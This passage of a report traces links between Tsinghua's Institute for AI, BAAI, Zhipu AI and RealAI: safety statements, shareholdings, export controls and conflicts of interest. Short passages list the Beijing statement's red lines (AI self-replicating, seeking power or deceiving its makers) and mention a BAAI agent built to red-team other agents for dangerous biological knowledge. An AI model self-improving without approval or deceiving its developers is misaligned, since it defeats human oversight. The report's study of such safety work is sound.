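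BAAI's recent work looks much more like that of an independent laboratory. In January 2026 *Nature* published its research on Emu, a family of models that work with several kinds of data, including text and images. At its conference that June, BAAI presented four AI agents that it described as self-developed, along with a first version of Physis, a model meant to predict how physical objects and scenes will change. China Securities Journal's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026) names one research partner for the agents, Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, which helped build a system for reading heart scans. It mentions no Tsinghua partner, but a newspaper report wouldn't necessarily list individual researchers, and some from Tsinghua may well have contributed.

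Some people still hold posts at both BAAI and a university. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, Yang is BAAI's chief scientist for the safety of large language models and an assistant professor at Peking University. Tsinghua people still take part in BAAI's events. At the 2024 conference, Zhang Ya-Qin spoke in the main session and Zhou Hao of AIR organised a session on AI for science.

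### AI safety

BAAI took up AI safety early. By October 2019 it had a research centre for AI ethics and safety and had published a set of principles, the Beijing Consensus on AI. Ding doubted BAAI's technical research but made an exception for its work on ethics and safety.

In March 2024 Beijing hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Zhang Hongjiang co-chaired it with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner. More than 30 experts attended, and Tsinghua AIR reports that they drafted and signed a joint statement. It called for worldwide cooperation to keep uncontrolled AI from threatening humanity's survival, and it set "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks,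 or deceiving its makers.

Three of the participants worked at Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, who directs I-AIIG, the university's AI policy institute. Zhang Hongjiang had ties to both Tsinghua and BAAI, as a visiting professor at AIR and chair of BAAI's advisory committee. ChinaTalk also reports that Xue and Zhang Hongjiang attended the meeting, linking Xue to I-AIIG and Zhang Hongjiang to BAAI. Neither account mentions Zhang Bo, although safe AI was the purpose of his research programme.

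The participants signed as individuals. Their signatures are good evidence of what some senior people at Tsinghua and BAAI think about extreme risks, but did not oblige either institution to test a model or hold one back. The same is true of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue published in *Science* two months later with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

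Institutional ties on safety are newer. Tsinghua and BAAI both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies that started work in February 2025 and is a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Membership commits an organisation to more than a professor's signature does, but the commitment is mostly to research and exchanges with foreign institutes.

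Foreign analysts treat BAAI and I-AIIG as separate partners. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which looks for Chinese bodies that foreign safety institutes could work with, puts both among its five most promising candidates and recommends both for international cooperation. It credits BAAI with all three of a safety institute's main functions: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. It credits I-AIIG with only international cooperation. The Institute for AI is not among the five.

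BAAI's safety work has also become more technical. One of its four agents from June 2026 looks for ways to make other AI agents reveal dangerous biological knowledge or design harmful proteins, so that developers can fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

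## How is it connected to the KEG laboratory and Zhipu AI?

Zhipu AI grew out of KEG, a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department, and is not a spin-off of the Institute for AI. The South China Morning Post's company profile, *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology*, also traces it to that department. The institute is connected to Zhipu through two of its research centres. One opened a few months before Zhipu was founded, with KEG's databases on its platform. The other appointed Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a major shareholder, as its director.

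### KEG and its people

KEG became known for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a paper, its author and the author's university. Its best-known system is AMiner, an academic search engine that Tang created and that has been online since 2006. To build it, the researchers had to combine records from many sources and work out which of several people with the same name had written each paper. Users can search for experts on a subject as well as papers. Tang says on his Tsinghua page that AMiner covers more than 136 million researchers and 200 million papers.

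The group later moved into language models, starting with the GLM method in 2021. In 2022 it released GLM-130B, an open model with 130 billion parameters that works in English and Chinese. The team made the chatbot ChatGLM by training GLM-130B further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. According to Tang, people have downloaded the small version of ChatGLM nearly 10 million times.

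Zhipu's three leaders met at KEG, where Tang earned his doctorate. According to Caixin Global's *This trio is charting the course for China's leading AI developer* (2026), Tang is chief scientist, Zhang Peng runs the business as chief executive, and Liu Debing, the chairman, handles capital. Li Juanzi, a KEG professor who has written many papers with Tang, sits on the board as a non-executive director. Tang is not on the board.

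KEG's work is hard to separate from Zhipu's. In the *Summary* of its draft prospectus (2025), Zhipu says that it launched GLM in 2021 as "China's first proprietary pre-trained large model framework". But neither the GLM paper from that year nor the CogView paper lists Zhipu among its institutions, although CogView is now in Zhipu's product range. Zhipu may well have done the engineering that turned these methods into products, but the published research was university work to which BAAI contributed.

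Zhipu has since grown larger than the laboratory. By June 2025 it had 657 people in research and development, more than the number of teachers in Tsinghua's School of Information Science and Technology.

### The Knowledge Intelligence Research Center

The Institute for AI opened this centre on 21 January 2019, along with a free platform for what it called knowledge computing. Xinhua's *Chinese university unveils open platform for AI knowledge computing* (2019) says the platform included AMiner, XLORE (an encyclopaedic knowledge graph built from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike) and HowNet, a knowledge graph of Chinese and English words. AMiner and XLORE came from KEG. Li Juanzi's biographies generally list her as the centre's director.

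The centre fit Zhang Bo's plan for third-generation AI, which would combine knowledge with data. At its opening, he said that deep learning was limited by its reliance on data and needed large, high-quality stores of knowledge.

Zhipu followed in June 2019. The same KEG researchers probably contributed their existing tools to the institute's platform and then founded the company on the same expertise. Five months is very little time for the new centre to have produced it, and AMiner was already about 13 years old.

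The institute and Zhipu did share the idea of combining data with knowledge. According to the South China Morning Post's profile, Zhipu built knowledge graphs with billions of entries to create a "data- and knowledge-driven cognitive engine", which is close to Zhang Bo's own language. This similarity is weak evidence of influence in either direction, since KEG had worked on knowledge graphs long before the institute existed.

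### The Foundation Model Research Center

This centre is the institute's most direct tie to Zhipu. Sun Maosong, the institute's executive vice dean, became the centre's chief scientist, and Tang became its director. A Zhipu representative spoke at the opening, as did people from the computer science department and the government of Qinghai province. The Tsinghua University announcement doesn't describe Zhipu as a founder or funder of the centre.

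The announcement is also undated. Wang Xiqin, who became Tsinghua's president in 2022, attended the ceremony, and Tang's slides for a 2024 conference talk list the centre and KEG as his two affiliations, so the centre opened between 2022 and 2024. The slides shorten the centre's name and don't mention the Institute for AI, so the audience couldn't have learned from them that the centre belonged to the institute.

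Tang's publication list is better evidence of what the centre's leaders do together. He and Huang Minlie, a deputy director, co-wrote *SafetyBench*, a 2024 test of how safe language models are. In the same year they wrote a paper with Zhu Jun, the director of the institute's theory centre, on training language models to match human preferences. That paper involved the heads of two of the institute's centres and is probably the closest thing to joint research inside the institute that includes Zhipu's chief scientist. But all three are also professors in the same department and could have written it without the institute. Liu Zhiyuan, the other deputy director, had already worked with Tang on GLM-130B.

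A Beijing Key Laboratory at Tsinghua, also devoted to foundation models, held a summit with Zhipu in January 2026. It may have succeeded the institute's centre, or both may exist. The city government awards the Beijing Key Laboratory title, and a laboratory that holds it need not belong to the Institute for AI.

Zhipu also works with parts of Tsinghua outside the institute. In October 2024, one of Zhipu's companies and the university's graduate school in Shenzhen opened a joint base for training professional-degree students, under a three-year agreement (Tsinghua SIGS, 2024).

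### Who owns Zhipu

Tang, Li, Zhang Peng, Liu Debing and Xu Bin, all from the founding group, control the largest block of votes. On 5 April 2023 they and three partnerships agreed to vote their shares together for as long as any of them holds shares. Tsinghua is not a party to the agreement.

Before the listing, Tang held 7.41% of the company directly and the group had 36.96% of the votes, according to Chang and Li's *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, which used figures from an April 2025 filing. The draft prospectus put the group at 33.03% in December 2025. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its legal English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and sold more shares in July. The company's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) gives the group's holding before and after the July sale.

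| Date | Founders' group | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 36.96% of votes | Preparation for the listing began |
| December 2025 | 33.03% of shares | Last figure before the listing |
| 9 July 2026 | 29.84% of shares | Hong Kong listing, with extra shares issued in February |
| 13 July 2026 | 28.6% of shares | Sale of 19.78 million new shares |

The founders don't seem to have sold any shares between December and July. Their 133 million shares in July come to exactly 33.03% of the shares that existed before the listing, so new shares account for the whole fall in their stake. Hong Kong's rules treat shareholders with 30% or more of the votes as controlling, and the draft prospectus used that term for the group. By July their stake had fallen below 30%, so the company called them only its "single largest group of shareholders". They probably still have a great deal of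 influence, because no one else is likely to have nearly as many votes.

Tang's own stake after the listing is less certain. If it fell in proportion to the group's, he directly held about 5.7% after the July sale, worth around HK$42 billion (US$5.4 billion) at the sale price. He may also have an interest through the partnerships.

These figures don't show whether Tsinghua owns part of Zhipu. The July announcement lists everyone outside the founders' group as "other shareholders", which could include a university holding company. Such a stake would connect Zhipu to Tsinghua as a whole, unless the shares came with some role for the Institute for AI.

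Zhipu had 86 registered patents in China when it prepared the draft prospectus, but the summary doesn't show whether any came from Tsinghua. According to the summary, employees and "certain consultants and advisors" sign agreements giving the company what they develop in their work for it. If a professor studies the same models at the university and the company, someone has to decide which job an idea came from.

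### Where the company stands

Zhipu now has a very high market value, but its sales are still small. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, Zhipu reported revenue of RMB724 million, up 132% in a year, and a loss of RMB4.7 billion. It spent RMB3.2 billion on research and development, more than four times its revenue.

Investors have been willing to pay for this. The company's market value reached HK$1 trillion on 22 June 2026 after it released GLM-5.2, which ranked second in the world on a leaderboard for building web pages. The July sale, at nearly 14 times the January listing price, raised HK$31.4 billion, as Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) reported.

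Knowledge Atlas Technology also plans a second listing, in Shanghai. Its *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) sets out an offering of between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company, with RMB12 billion of the planned RMB15 billion going to foundation models. The largest offering would reduce the founders' group's stake to roughly 26%. The company had finished the required pre-listing tutoring by 7 July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), but still needed regulators' approval. It also asked shareholders to change its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., but was still using the old name on announcements in July.

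### RealAI

The case for calling RealAI a spin-off of the Institute for AI is much stronger than the case for Zhipu. RealAI was founded in 2018 and works on the security of AI systems, including finding their weaknesses and detecting faked video. Press accounts generally say that the institute incubated the company, with Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun as its chief scientists.

Its subject is also closer to Zhang Bo's concern with fragile AI. But "incubated" can mean anything from advice and office space to a shareholding, so the word alone doesn't show that the institute owns any of RealAI. Since the institute and RealAI date from the same year, much of the research behind the company must have come from Zhu's existing group in the computer science department.

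### Safety commitments and export controls

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess their most capable models for severe risks, set limits on the risk they would accept, and not develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep within those limits. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to the company, not to KEG or the Institute for AI, even where the same professor works on the models.

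Tang has since made safety part of Zhipu's research plan. In a July 2026 letter to staff, covered in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), he listed "extreme safety governance" as one of four technical priorities. He also singled out mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches its decisions. Zhang Bo wanted explainable AI too, but he hoped to achieve it by building knowledge into the system, whereas interpretability researchers mostly try to understand existing models.

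Another of Tang's four priorities is "fully self-training", which could conflict with the 2024 Beijing statement's red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval. That depends on how much of the process Zhipu leaves to the model, and Tang's list is too brief to show this.

The United States added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. American and some foreign suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on the list. The prospectus *Summary* says that Zhipu hadn't relied on such items and expected no material harm to its business, assuming the rules weren't tightened. The United States added BAAI to the list in March 2025.

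According to Zhipu, the January listing covers only the company and its subsidiaries, so it named no Tsinghua unit. The fact that some professors have worked at both BAAI and Tsinghua doesn't extend BAAI's listing to the university either. But a supplier would need a licence to sell goods to a Tsinghua laboratory if it knew they would end up with Zhipu, so foreign suppliers have a reason to ask more questions when a professor holds posts at both Tsinghua and Zhipu.

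### A public centre and a founder's company

Tsinghua's leaders argued for close ties with companies when they opened the Foundation Model Research Center. Wang called for cooperation among government, universities and business, and linked the centre to China's control of its own core technologies. Zhang Yaoxue, the institute's head, hoped it would help bring research into industry.

Zhipu is a strong example of what they wanted. It had a commercial platform in 2021, the year the GLM paper came out. It could also raise far more money than a university laboratory. Training large models is so expensive that Tsinghua's researchers had relied on BAAI's computers for their early ones. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrates Zhipu as the world's first listed company whose main business is general-purpose foundation models. The public has also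 had some direct benefit, because the researchers released many of their models and much of their code.

A centre director with billions of Hong Kong dollars in one company may find it hard to treat that company like any other. He could steer students towards problems the company needs solved, or hold back a result that would help a competitor. There is no evidence that Tang has done either. Wang did tell the new centre to balance "individual and collective interests", although he may have meant credit among researchers rather than money.

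Zhipu's draft prospectus supports its account of AutoGLM, the company's agent for operating phones and computers, by citing leading results on the AgentBench benchmark. Tang and Huang Minlie both co-wrote AgentBench, but the summary doesn't mention this where it cites the result. An investor would reasonably want to know that the company's chief scientist helped write the test. The score may still be sound, and outsiders can check it because the benchmark's code is public.

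Now that Zhipu is listed on the stock market, it must publish its founders' combined holding and its dealings with related parties, which makes some of these interests easier to see. Its board has reviewed such dealings from January 2023 to March 2026 and judged them fairly priced. A contract with Tsinghua would probably not count as a related-party dealing merely because a shareholder teaches there, so the disclosures could omit the transactions that matter most for the centre.
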